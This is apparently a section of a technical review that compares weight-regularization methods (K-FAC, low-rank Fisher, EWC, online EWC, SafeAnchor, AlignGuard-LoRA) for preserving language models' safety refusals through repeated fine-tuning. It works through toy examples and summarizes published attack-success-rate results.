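Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps some of the interactions within each layer. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) gives the derivation for one linear layer. Let $x$ be the layer's input and $g$ the gradient with respect to its output. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is $g_i x_j$, so the Fisher entry for a pair of weights is the average of a product of four numbers. K-FAC splits that average in two:

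$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, x_j x_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[x_j x_l].$$

This is exact if the products of output gradients are unrelated to the products of inputs. The procedure for a penalty is then:

1. Run the alignment prompts and their answers through the model and record $x$ for each layer.
2. Backpropagate each answer's log probability and record $g$.
3. Average $xx^{\top}$ to get a matrix $C_x$, and $gg^{\top}$ to get a matrix $C_g$.
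4. During fine-tuning, penalize the change $\Delta$ in the layer's weights by $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\Delta^{\top}C_g\,\Delta\,C_x)$.

In the two-weight example, $C_x$ is the matrix with 0.9 off the diagonal and $C_g$ is 1. K-FAC therefore recovers the whole Fisher and penalizes the dangerous change 19 times as much as the safe one.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the two factors have 33.6 million entries between them, only twice as many as the diagonal. For a wider layer, with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, they take nearly four times as much space as the diagonal. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses K-FAC to keep separately trained updates from interfering when added together. Its penalty raised memory use from 6.8 to 8.3 gigabytes when only the attention layers were trained, but according to the paper,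 storage grows with the square of a layer's width.

Some penalties simplify K-FAC further. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026) describes one for speech recognition that computes a scale for each layer from the average diagonal entries of the two factors and clips it to between 1 and 5. Such a scale can protect some layers more than others, but it doesn't capture which weights within a layer act together.

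K-FAC still leaves out what Sweeney calls the cross-layer blocks, which describe how changes in different layers combine. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, both equal to 1. Raising the first to 1.1 and lowering the second to 0.9 reduces the output by only 1%, but a layer-by-layer penalty penalizes both changes in full. A language model also applies each layer at every token, so the gradient for a weight is a sum over tokens of products $g_i x_j$, and K-FAC requires a further assumption about how the tokens combine.

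### A few important directions

If a handful of directions account for most of the Fisher, it may be enough to store those. Any Fisher matrix can be written as

$$F = \sum_k \mu_k\, v_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \delta^{\top}F\,\delta = \sum_k \mu_k\,(v_k\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where the eigenvectors $v_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the eigenvalue $\mu_k$ is the Fisher information along each. A low-rank approximation keeps the few largest terms. In the two-weight example, the direction in which both weights rise together has an eigenvalue of 1.9, and the direction in which they move oppositely has 0.1. Keeping only the first gives the right penalty, 0.475, for the dangerous change and zero for the other.

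Power iteration finds the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue without storing $F$. It starts with a random direction $v$, replaces it with the average of $s\,(s\cdot v)$ over the sampled answers, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies $v$ by $F$, so the most sensitive direction gradually dominates. The same procedure finds further eigenvectors if the ones already found are removed from $v$ in each round.

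Each eigenvector has one number per weight, so ten of them take ten times as much space as the diagonal, or 160 gigabytes at 16 bits for a model with eight billion weights. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a single vector describes almost the whole empirical Fisher in image generators working on very noisy images, because the gradients of different examples point in nearly the same direction. That vector takes no more space than the diagonal, but the result depends on the noise and may not carry over to language models.

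Guo and colleagues use the leading eigenvectors to define a safety-relevant subspace, the set of directions in which small changes most affect an aligned model's answers to safety prompts. To second order, the damage is at least half the smallest eigenvalue they keep, times the squared length of the change within that subspace. It is at most half the largest eigenvalue times the squared length of the whole change. L2-SP keeps the whole change short, which lowers this upper limit and so limits the damage in every direction without identifying which ones are dangerous.

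A low-rank penalty has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalize movement outside the chosen directions. Many small effects can add up in the unpenalized directions, and an important direction may be missing from the chosen set because too few prompts revealed it. A weak L2-SP term on the remaining directions would limit the damage from both problems.

*AlignMerge* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind when merging models. It penalizes only the part of an update that lies in a low-rank alignment subspace. The subspace's leading directions are concentrated in the later layers, so the penalty barely constrains the early layers. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues studied, by contrast, the highest Fisher values were in the first layers.

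### Fisher information for a low-rank update

Even a LoRA adapter is usually too large for a full Fisher matrix, which would take 17 gigabytes for a rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. Published methods therefore still approximate the Fisher, either for the factors $B$ and $A$ or for their product.

*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* compares these choices on an image classifier that learned 100 classes in ten stages. In the table, stability is the share of earlier accuracy that the model kept, and plasticity is its accuracy on each new stage relative to a model trained on that stage alone:

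| Fisher estimate | Final accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Plasticity (%) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 | 0 |
| Full weights, computed once in advance | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 | 1 |
| $B$ and $A$ separately | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 | 4 |
| Product $BA$ (EWC-LoRA) | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 | 6 |

Penalizing the product retained about as much as penalizing the factors separately and interfered less with new learning. This is expected, since only the product affects the model. But EWC-LoRA still uses a diagonal Fisher for the entries of the product, so it has the same error as ordinary EWC when two entries of the weight matrix act together, as in the two-weight example.

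The method also worked on language models, though it was tested on text classification rather than refusals. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it averaged 63.1% across three task orders, compared with 60.3% for the better of two other LoRA methods. The comparison did not include a uniform penalty.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, did include one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school math and measured what it lost on three tests of common sense and science. Their penalty acts on $B$ and $A$ separately, and they report a setting that favors retention and one that favors learning:

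| Training | Old tests (%) | Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Diagonal Fisher, favoring retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Uniform penalty, favoring retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Diagonal Fisher, favoring learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Uniform penalty, favoring learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

The two penalties differed by less than the variation between repeated runs when tuned for learning. When tuned for retention, the uniform penalty retained slightly more but lost more than six points on math. Sliwa and colleagues tried seven strengths of their own penalty and concluded that the Fisher information helps significantly.

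K-FAC, however, did no better than the diagonal. The paper's partial explanation is that K-FAC on the two factors collapses into a much simpler structure for the full weight matrix and treats all the low-rank terms alike. The starting point may also matter. The Fisher was estimated on a new adapter, where it is zero for $A$, so every version of the penalty should in effect constrain only $B$. The result is therefore weak evidence about K-FAC on the full weights.

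### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA applies the idea of important directions to refusals. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, divide each LoRA update $\Delta W$ into two parts:

1. Compute an empirical Fisher matrix $F$, the average of $\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$, from gradients of the loss.
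2. Find its eigenvectors and put the $m$ with the largest eigenvalues into a matrix $U_m$.
3. Project the update onto those directions to get the "alignment-critical" part, $\Delta W_A = U_m U_m^{\top}\Delta W$.
4. Treat the remainder, $\Delta W_T = \Delta W - \Delta W_A$, as the task-specific part.

As written, the projection multiplies the weight matrix from the left, so $F$ has one row for each output of the layer instead of one for each weight. This makes $F$ small enough to store, but $F$ doesn't capture which inputs act together.

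Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\|F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\|^2 + \lambda_T\|H^{1/2}\Delta W_T\|^2 + \lambda_{NC}\bigl[\alpha E_{\text{overlap}} + (1-\alpha)E_{\text{angle}}\bigr].$$

The first penalty is a version of EWC restricted to the leading directions. The second limits the rest of the update. It can be weighted by $H$, and is uniform if $H$ is the identity. The bracket contains two "collision" penalties. One discourages the two parts of the update from changing the same entries of the weight matrix, and the other encourages them to point in different directions.

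The loss in step 1 is a serious problem because Das and colleagues define it on the new task, whereas EWC computes the Fisher on the behavior it has to preserve. Large eigenvalues therefore mark directions that matter for math or movie reviews, and restricting changes along them could obstruct learning without protecting refusals. Das and colleagues tested the connection to safety by projecting updates onto these directions, and found that even small components along the leading ones considerably reduced refusal accuracy. This is useful evidence that the directions important for the new task overlap with those important for refusals, but computing the Fisher on harmful requests and refusals would address the problem directly.

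The AlignGuard-LoRA paper tests safety with DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmful one-line prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. It compares AlignGuard-LoRA with ordinary LoRA, full fine-tuning and the original aligned model after fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on ten language tasks. Ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning refused fewer harmful prompts and produced more toxic text. AlignGuard-LoRA stayed closer to the original and reduced the deterioration by up to 50%, so about half of it may remain even in the best case. The harmless prompts are mostly plain questions, such as which planet is known for its red color, so they would reveal only severe over-refusal.

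Das and colleagues also fit curves to the loss on general text after fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of data from 12 domains. For scientific papers, they interpret a drop in the curve's relative error from 0.48 to 0.31 as a sign of better retention. But this error measures how well the curve fits the results, so it can be low even when the model has forgotten a lot.

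The ablation doesn't establish how much the Fisher penalty contributes to safety. It adds the Fisher penalty, the task-specific penalty and the collision penalties in turn to ordinary LoRA, but it reports accuracy on the new tasks, not safety. The safety comparison includes only the complete method. Its benefit could come from the Fisher directions, the collision penalties or a smaller update, which a uniform penalty would also produce. Separating these would require a refusal test that compares the Fisher penalty alone with L2-SP and a projection onto random directions, all tuned to the same new-task accuracy.

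## What should the penalty refer to after several updates?

L2-SP and EWC protect an aligned model through one round of fine-tuning by pulling it toward a single anchor. But developers often fine-tune a model more than once. Bach and colleagues point out that organizations keep adding knowledge and adapting to new requirements, and that each round can weaken the alignment. Before the second round, the developer has to choose whether the anchor should be the aligned checkpoint or the model from the first round.

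The developer can anchor the penalty to the aligned checkpoint for every update (a fixed anchor) or to the latest model each time (a moving anchor). The developer can also store one penalty per past task, and together these pull the weights toward the aligned checkpoint and the result of every later update.

### One weight and ten updates

Suppose a single weight has an aligned value of 0, and every update has the loss $\tfrac12(\delta-1)^2$, which has curvature $h = 1$ and pulls the weight toward 1. The penalty is uniform with a strength of 4. If the anchor stays fixed at 0, the weight ends every update at $1/(1+4) = 0.2$.

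With a moving anchor at $a$, an update ends at $(1+4a)/5$, which closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. After $k$ updates the weight is at

$$\delta_k = 1 - 0.8^k,$$

or 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 after the first three and 0.89 after ten. A moving anchor limits how far each update goes, but it puts no limit on the total.

The size of the penalty does not show this. It falls from 0.08 at the end of the first update to 0.0014 at the end of the tenth, because each step is shorter than the one before. The same penalty would be 1.6 if measured from the aligned checkpoint.

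A developer can create a moving anchor by accident. If each round trains a new LoRA adapter and then merges it into the frozen weights, weight decay on the next adapter pulls the weights toward the merged model, which has already drifted.

A fixed anchor, however, does nothing to preserve what the model learned in earlier updates. Suppose that training on medicine moved the weight to 0.2 and that the next update, on law, does not depend on that weight. A fixed anchor would pull the weight back toward 0, undoing some of the medical training, while a moving anchor would leave it at 0.2.

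### Online EWC

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, proposed online EWC for networks that learn a long series of tasks. It keeps one anchor, at the latest weights, and one running Fisher estimate. While the network learns a new task, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \gamma F_{\text{old},i}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{latest},i})^2 ,$$

and afterwards the running estimate becomes

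$$F_{\text{new}} = \gamma F_{\text{old}} + F_{\text{task}} .$$

The decay factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so older tasks gradually count for less in the penalty. Schwarz and colleagues consider this necessary because a network of fixed size has to forget something to make room for new tasks.

If the first task was alignment, its Fisher information fades too. After ten updates, it keeps $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of its original weight with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 60% with $\gamma = 0.95$. Schwarz and colleagues used 0.95 in their test on 50 alphabets, where the first alphabet's Fisher information would have kept only 8% of its weight after one pass through the other 49.

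They also normalize each task's Fisher information, since otherwise tasks with larger values would get more protection. They expected larger values to come from models more certain of their outputs, but in the earlier two-way example, a more confident refusal had smaller Fisher information. Without normalization, later tasks could therefore outweigh the alignment term. With normalization and no decay, alignment counts as much as any other single task, so it makes up one eleventh of the running total after ten updates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it makes up about 5%.

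Turning off the decay solves only part of the problem, because the anchor still moves. The running Fisher then holds the important weights firmly, but at their latest values instead of their aligned ones. Schwarz and colleagues warn that this will make the network remember older tasks less well.

### Huszár's objection to separate penalties

The original description of EWC allowed more than one anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that, with a third task, EWC can use two separate penalties or combine them into one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. Huszár objected in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) that separate penalties count the first task twice. He repeated the objection in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), a letter to the journal that had published EWC.

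The one-weight example shows the double counting. Let the alignment loss be $\tfrac12 \cdot 4\delta^2$, with every later loss as before. The first update ends at 0.2, and this position already reflects the pull toward 0. Adding the alignment loss and the first update's loss gives

$$\tfrac12\cdot 4\delta^2 + \tfrac12(\delta-1)^2 = \tfrac12\cdot 5\,(\delta-0.2)^2 + \text{const},$$

so a single penalty of strength 5, centered on the latest weight, represents both of them exactly. Separate penalties instead put a strength of 4 at 0 and a strength of 1 at 0.2. Their sum also has a strength of 5, but its center is at 0.04. The alignment loss has pulled the weight toward 0 once during the first update and now does so again.

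This is how the different rules compare over ten updates:

| Rule | After 1 update | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor, strength 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Moving anchor, strength 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| One penalty per past task | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Online EWC without decay | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
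| Training on all the data together | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Online EWC without decay matches joint training exactly because all the losses here are quadratic. Separate penalties leave the weight at 0.2, which shows the bias toward earlier tasks that Huszár described. He added that researchers may never notice this bias because a larger $\lambda$ for later tasks can partly offset it. He also derived corrected centers for keeping separate penalties, for example to revisit an old dataset. Here, the corrected center for each later penalty is 1, the optimum of that task alone, rather than the weight where its training ended.

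Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that this argument's assumptions hold for the simple linear regression in Huszár's letter but not for more complex tasks like theirs, so choosing between the approximations would require experiments.

Schwarz and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original EWC paper, trained a network on one alphabet and then on 49 more. They found no significant difference between online EWC and separate penalties in how well the network retained the first alphabet. After one pass, average accuracy over all 50 alphabets was 70.0% for online EWC, 67.3% for separate penalties and 26.2% for plain training. The gap between the two EWC versions is small compared with the variation between task orders. Online EWC stored about 0.45 million numbers, while separate penalties needed 11.1 million.

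In another test, Schwarz and colleagues trained a very small network on five versions of the shuffled-digit task. They left the settings untuned to imitate a hard problem on which training stops before it reaches an optimum. Separate penalties kept accuracy on the first version higher than online EWC did. The researchers concluded that online EWC is often better when training converges and the network can satisfy all the penalties, but that separate penalties put more weight on the earliest tasks.

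Later researchers have mostly agreed with Huszár on the mathematics. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) calls online EWC the "more mathematically sound variant", and van de Ven used the online version in his comparison of Fisher estimates.

### When the first task is alignment

Huszár's argument assumes that every task should have the influence its data would have in joint training. That is reasonable for a series of alphabets, but a developer who wants to preserve refusals doesn't want ten customer datasets to outweigh the alignment data. At 0.71, online EWC without decay reaches the best compromise among all eleven losses, but the alignment loss has risen by about 1.02, compared with 0.08 at 0.2. Under Huszár's derivation of the posterior, the bias toward the first task is an error, but it may be what this developer needs.

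One option is to use online EWC and exempt only the alignment Fisher from decay. In the one-weight example with $\gamma = 0.9$, this lowers the final position from 0.82 to 0.75. The improvement is small because most of the drift comes from moving the anchor.

A separate fixed penalty works better in this example. The developer keeps the aligned checkpoint and its Fisher information permanently, and adds online EWC for the later tasks only:

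$$\frac{\lambda_A}{2}\sum_i F_{A,i}(\theta_i-\theta^{*}_{A,i})^2 + \frac{\lambda_R}{2}\sum_i F_{R,i}(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{latest},i})^2 .$$

Here $A$ marks the alignment terms and $R$ the running ones. With an alignment strength of 4, the weight stays at 0.2 whether or not the later tasks decay. Each new task's loss then remains at 0.32, compared with 0.04 if the weight were 0.71. In a real model, this increase in loss may be smaller if the new tasks can mostly use weights with little alignment Fisher information.

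Saving memory is a poor reason to prefer a moving anchor. For each weight, two quadratic penalties with different anchors add up to a single quadratic, centered on the average of the anchors, with each anchor weighted by its penalty strength times its Fisher value. The developer can compute the combined centers and strengths before each update and keep the original alignment files on disk, so training takes no more memory than ordinary EWC.

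A fixed penalty can still become inaccurate, because the Fisher information describes the model only near the weights where the developer computed it. Ten updates may change many unprotected weights, which may make other weights important for refusals. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that all the old Fishers should be recomputed at the new weights, but they call this infeasible. Recomputing only the alignment Fisher is feasible, since it takes one pass over a few hundred safety prompts.

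However, re-estimating the Fisher on safety prompts doesn't restore refusals that the model has already lost. In the two-way example, the true Fisher is higher at a refusal probability of 0.9 than at 0.99, so a new estimate would strengthen the protection as refusals began to weaken. But the Fisher is as high at 0.1 as at 0.9, and at 0.1 a penalty centered on the latest weights would preserve the model's tendency to comply.

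Freezing weights is the strictest kind of fixed reference, but even freezing the weights that seem most important can leave room for damage through the others. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task and measured harmful behavior under four kinds of attack. Freezing half the weights, chosen for their relevance to safety, lowered the average harmfulness score from 53.8 to 18.4. Freezing only 10% of the coefficients in a new coordinate system, built once from safety examples and kept fixed throughout fine-tuning, gave a lower score, 14.7.

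Of these options, only re-estimation on safety prompts seems to have a published test on a language model through several updates. No one appears to have compared a fixed alignment penalty with a moving one on refusals, or tested online EWC with an undecayed alignment term. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on one task at a time. Bach and colleagues included EWC in a four-task safety experiment, but they compared it with other methods and did not compare anchors.

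### SafeAnchor

The test of re-estimation comes from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*. They adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct to medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples for each. SafeAnchor uses Fisher information to decide which directions to block, and it works as follows:

1. Compute the empirical Fisher matrix for each LoRA layer on 500 examples, which include refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.
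2. Keep the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total. On average, about eight per layer are enough.
3. During training, remove the part of the new task's gradient that lies along these directions. Layers with little Fisher information get a looser restriction.
4. Add a KL penalty on changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples, relative to the model from before the current update.
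5. After each domain, measure the refusal rate on 200 other harmful prompts. If it is below 95% of the original model's rate, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current domain's data.
6. Recompute the Fisher matrix at the new weights and merge the old and new directions.

SafeAnchor therefore combines moving and fixed references. The KL penalty measures change from the previous model, so it could allow the slow drift of the one-weight example. Blocking gradient directions uses no anchor, so that step cannot pull the model back if its refusals weaken in another way. The refusal test is the safeguard against slow drift because it always compares the current model with the original.

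The safety score is the average of three measures: the refusal rate on harmful prompts, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. Only a third of it concerns refusals, so it can't be read as an attack success rate. After all three domains, the results were:

| Training | Safety, Llama | New tasks, Llama | Safety, Mistral | New tasks, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
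| LoRA without a penalty | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| LoRA with EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

EWC prevented slightly less than a fifth of the safety loss on both models and lowered scores on the new tasks by about three points. This is weak evidence against an EWC penalty designed for alignment. Guo, Wu and Yiu recomputed the baseline's Fisher for each domain, and they describe EWC as preserving task performance, whereas they use the Fisher for safety. If the baseline's Fisher came from the medical and legal data, the penalty mainly protected medical and legal skills. Mixing 10% safety examples into each domain's training data did better than EWC on Llama, with a safety score of 64.8.

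On Llama, plain LoRA lost 13.1 points of safety in the first update, 16.8 in the second and 17.9 in the third, while SafeAnchor lost about two points each time. SafeAnchor's final score was nearly the same in all six orderings of the three domains. When Guo, Wu and Yiu added finance and science, for five updates in total, its score fell to 81.6, still a loss of about two points per update. SafeAnchor greatly slowed the decline in safety, but the decline showed no sign of stopping over the five updates.

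Re-estimation raised SafeAnchor's final safety score on Llama from 80.1 to 85.2. Most of the protection came from blocking the gradient, which gave a score of 82.4 before the KL penalty and the refusal test were added. It's unclear how much of the five-point gain from re-estimation would carry over to EWC on the full weights, because the published algorithm starts a new adapter for each domain. The same direction in an adapter's parameters can produce a different change to the model when the adapter's random starting values change.

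## Do the penalties keep models refusing harmful requests?

In most published tests, EWC lowers the share of harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answers, but it prevents anywhere from most of the damage to almost none of it. The results vary partly because researchers have nearly always tested EWC as a baseline for another method. They rarely report the penalty's strength or the prompts they used to estimate the Fisher information. Most of the evidence on L2-SP comes from methods that only resemble it.

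### One round of harmless fine-tuning

Alssum and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took Llama-2-7B, a base model without safety training, and trained it on their 10,000 alignment prompts. They then fine-tuned the aligned checkpoint separately on 5,000 math problems, 5,000 movie reviews and 10,000 Python coding tasks, using LoRA at rank 8 and three passes over the data. None of this data was harmful. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

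| Training | Math | Movie reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

MagMax merges the alignment update and the new task's update after training, keeping whichever is larger for each weight. A-GEM and Dark Experience Replay both store a few hundred safety examples. A-GEM checks whether each training step would raise the loss on those examples and, if so, removes the part of the gradient responsible. Dark Experience Replay also stores the aligned model's raw output scores and penalizes changes to them.

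EWC reduced the attack success rate by about a third on math, three quarters on reviews and four fifths on code. Fine-tuning had done the most damage on math, and even with EWC the model still answered almost half of the harmful prompts. On code, the model with EWC solved fewer than half as many coding problems as it did after plain fine-tuning, so it may be safer partly because it learned less.

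Learning without Forgetting is a useful comparison because, like EWC, it needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. It penalizes changes to the model's final hidden states on the customer's own data. On math, its ASR was 2.7%, compared with 44.8% for EWC. The Learning without Forgetting figures may contain a small copying error, since the paper gives identical ASRs for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, while another of its tables gives 2.8% for clean math. The gap to EWC is far too large for such an error to affect the comparison.

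The plain runs also used weight decay of 0.1, but at their learning rate it would have shrunk each adapter factor by less than 1% over the 3,000 training steps on math. Plain fine-tuning therefore had almost nothing pulling the model back toward its original weights.

### Was the penalty strong enough?

Alssum and colleagues don't report a value of $\lambda$ for EWC or describe a search for one. Their formula uses the aligned checkpoint as the anchor, and they present the Fisher information as a measure of importance for the old task, which is safety, but they don't describe the data sample used to estimate it.

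The results look as if the same penalty strength was used for all three tasks. On math, EWC lowered accuracy by only one point and left ASR high, as a weak penalty would. On code, it kept both ASR and coding ability low, as a strong penalty would. A higher $\lambda$ might therefore have protected refusals much better on math, and a lower one might have preserved some of the coding ability. This is a guess from two pairs of numbers, but it makes 44.8% a poor estimate of the best EWC can do.

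Alssum and colleagues dropped EWC after this experiment. They tested only Dark Experience Replay, A-GEM and Learning without Forgetting on poisoned data, and they also left EWC out of the over-refusal tests and the tests on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Their evidence on EWC therefore covers one model and three tasks, with no error bars.

The missing poisoned-data test matters because other methods' results on clean data poorly predicted their results on poisoned data. On math, A-GEM's attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 16.6% when 10% of the data was poisoned. The rate for Learning without Forgetting was 2.7% with 10% poisoned and 55.6% with 20%. Dark Experience Replay reached only 4.8% with 30% poisoned. It kept training on correct refusals throughout, which neither Learning without Forgetting nor EWC does.

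### Four tasks in a row

Bach and colleagues tested EWC on three models that their developers had already aligned: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is the largest model in any EWC safety test described here. They fine-tuned each model on general instructions from the Dolly dataset, then on math, medical questions and reading comprehension. They used LoRA at rank 32 and made one pass over each dataset.

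The safety test was AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The figures below are averages over the four stages of training and three random seeds:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Random sample of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
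| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Moderate-gradient examples only | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

O-LoRA trains each task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. The last row is Bach and colleagues' proposed method, which trains on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

EWC more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen2.5 but made little difference on the other two models. Before this training, the ASR was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama-3.1, so EWC prevented about 56% of the increase on Qwen2.5 and about 10% on Llama-3.1. In the SafeAnchor experiments, it prevented just under a fifth of the loss.

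Fine-tuning on a random sample of the data, presumably a fifth of it, left Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 safer than EWC did, with scores on the new tasks that were no lower.

The KL penalty did worse than EWC on all three models, even though EWC approximates a KL penalty. This is probably because the two penalties used different prompts. The KL penalty used the fine-tuning data, which contains no harmful requests, so it limited changes to the model's answers about math and medicine. But Learning without Forgetting also used only fine-tuning data and worked well for Alssum and colleagues, so the penalty's strength, or its use of hidden states rather than output probabilities, may also matter.

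### Did EWC make Llama-3.1 less safe?

Bach and colleagues write that EWC "notably worsens safety on LLaMA-3.1", but the figures they cite show a small improvement, from 44.2% without EWC to 40.2% with it.

A different test, HarmBench, did give a result in the direction the paper describes. HarmBench is more varied and includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.1's ASR on it was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% with plain fine-tuning, with reported spreads of 6.7 and 3.7 points. If those spreads are standard deviations over the three seeds, the 3.2-point difference is only about 0.7 of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Together, the two tests are consistent with EWC having had no effect on this model's safety.

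The order of the tasks changed the result much more. Under EWC, Llama-3.1's ASR on AdvBench was 40.2% in the original order, 15.5% when it learned medicine before math, and 12.8% with reading comprehension second, medicine third and math last. The paper has no plain fine-tuning result for the two alternative orders, so the lower figures could mean that those orders weaken refusals less, not that EWC works better in them. Random sampling had an ASR of 7.8% in the first alternative order, lower than EWC, and 15.5% in the second, higher than EWC.

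### Which behavior did the penalty protect?

Bach and colleagues do not say which data they used to compute the Fisher information or what value of $\lambda$ they chose. Their general formula for this family of methods penalizes distance from the weights after the previous task. If their EWC followed this formula, the weights it pulled the model toward changed three times and were those of the aligned model only during the first task.

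The Fisher information probably changed from task to task as well. Bach and colleagues describe EWC as a method "designed to protect task-critical parameters" and contrast it with methods that preserve alignment. They also set out to avoid needing safety data during the updates. An EWC baseline consistent with this would have estimated parameter importance on Dolly, then on math, and so on, and mainly protected those skills. Only alignment came before the first task, and the developers of these models have not released all of their alignment data, so it's unclear what the penalty did at that stage.

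The same doubt applies to the EWC baseline in the SafeAnchor paper, so neither experiment is a good test of EWC with a fixed anchor and a Fisher estimate from harmful and harmless prompts. They do show that people shouldn't expect a standard continual-learning version of EWC to preserve refusals.

### An early test with harmful data

EWC was used as a safety baseline before either of these papers. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) proposed an alignment method that disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that later fine-tuning has less effect, and compared it with ordinary safety training followed by EWC with $\lambda = 10^9$.

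They aligned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 movie reviews, replacing some of them with harmful examples. Their harmful score is the share of 500 new harmful instructions to which the model gives an unsafe answer, as judged by a moderation model. It is a form of ASR. The scores were:

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | EWC |
|---|---|---|
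| 0% | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 50.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 50.6 |

EWC stopped the harmful examples from making the model worse. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model trained with EWC was 9.4 points safer than the one trained with plain fine-tuning, but when the data was clean it was slightly less safe. Even in the best case, the model gave unsafe answers to about half of the instructions, so there wasn't much alignment to preserve.

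The constant score is strange. Huang and colleagues report exactly 50.6% (253 unsafe answers out of 500) for nine runs that differ in the harmful share or the amount of data. The models were not identical, since their accuracy on the reviews varied between 80.6% and 88.6%. The penalty may have held the relevant weights so firmly that no answer changed category, but one would expect at least a few of the 500 to change. Huang and colleagues mention that the score stays the same but don't explain why.

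The largest improvement was on math, where EWC lowered the harmful score from 68.4% to 51.4%, but the model also learned very little math. Some of the safety gain may come from how the two runs used LoRA. Plain fine-tuning merged the aligned adapter into the model and trained a new one, whereas EWC continued training the aligned adapter because its penalty is computed by comparing the new factors with the old ones. In a separate experiment without EWC, continuing to train the old adapter lowered the harmful score by 7 points on math and raised it by 2.5 points on movie reviews.

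Huang and colleagues also combined EWC with their own alignment method and tried three values of $\lambda$, which makes this one of the few safety experiments to vary the strength of the penalty at all. A tenth of the data was harmful by default. Before fine-tuning, the model's harmful score was 43.8%. Afterward it was:

| EWC's λ | Movie reviews | Math |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | 48.2 | 69.4 |
| $10^6$ | 48.8 | 69.8 |
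| $10^9$ | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| $10^{12}$ | 43.0 | 42.8 |

On movie reviews, a penalty strength of $10^9$ removed most of the safety damage and lowered accuracy by less than two points, but on math it did not improve safety. At $10^{12}$, the harmful score returned to its starting level on both tasks, but accuracy on the reviews fell to 54.4%, close to guessing between two labels. If a useful strength for math exists, it lies between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, a range the experiments didn't cover.

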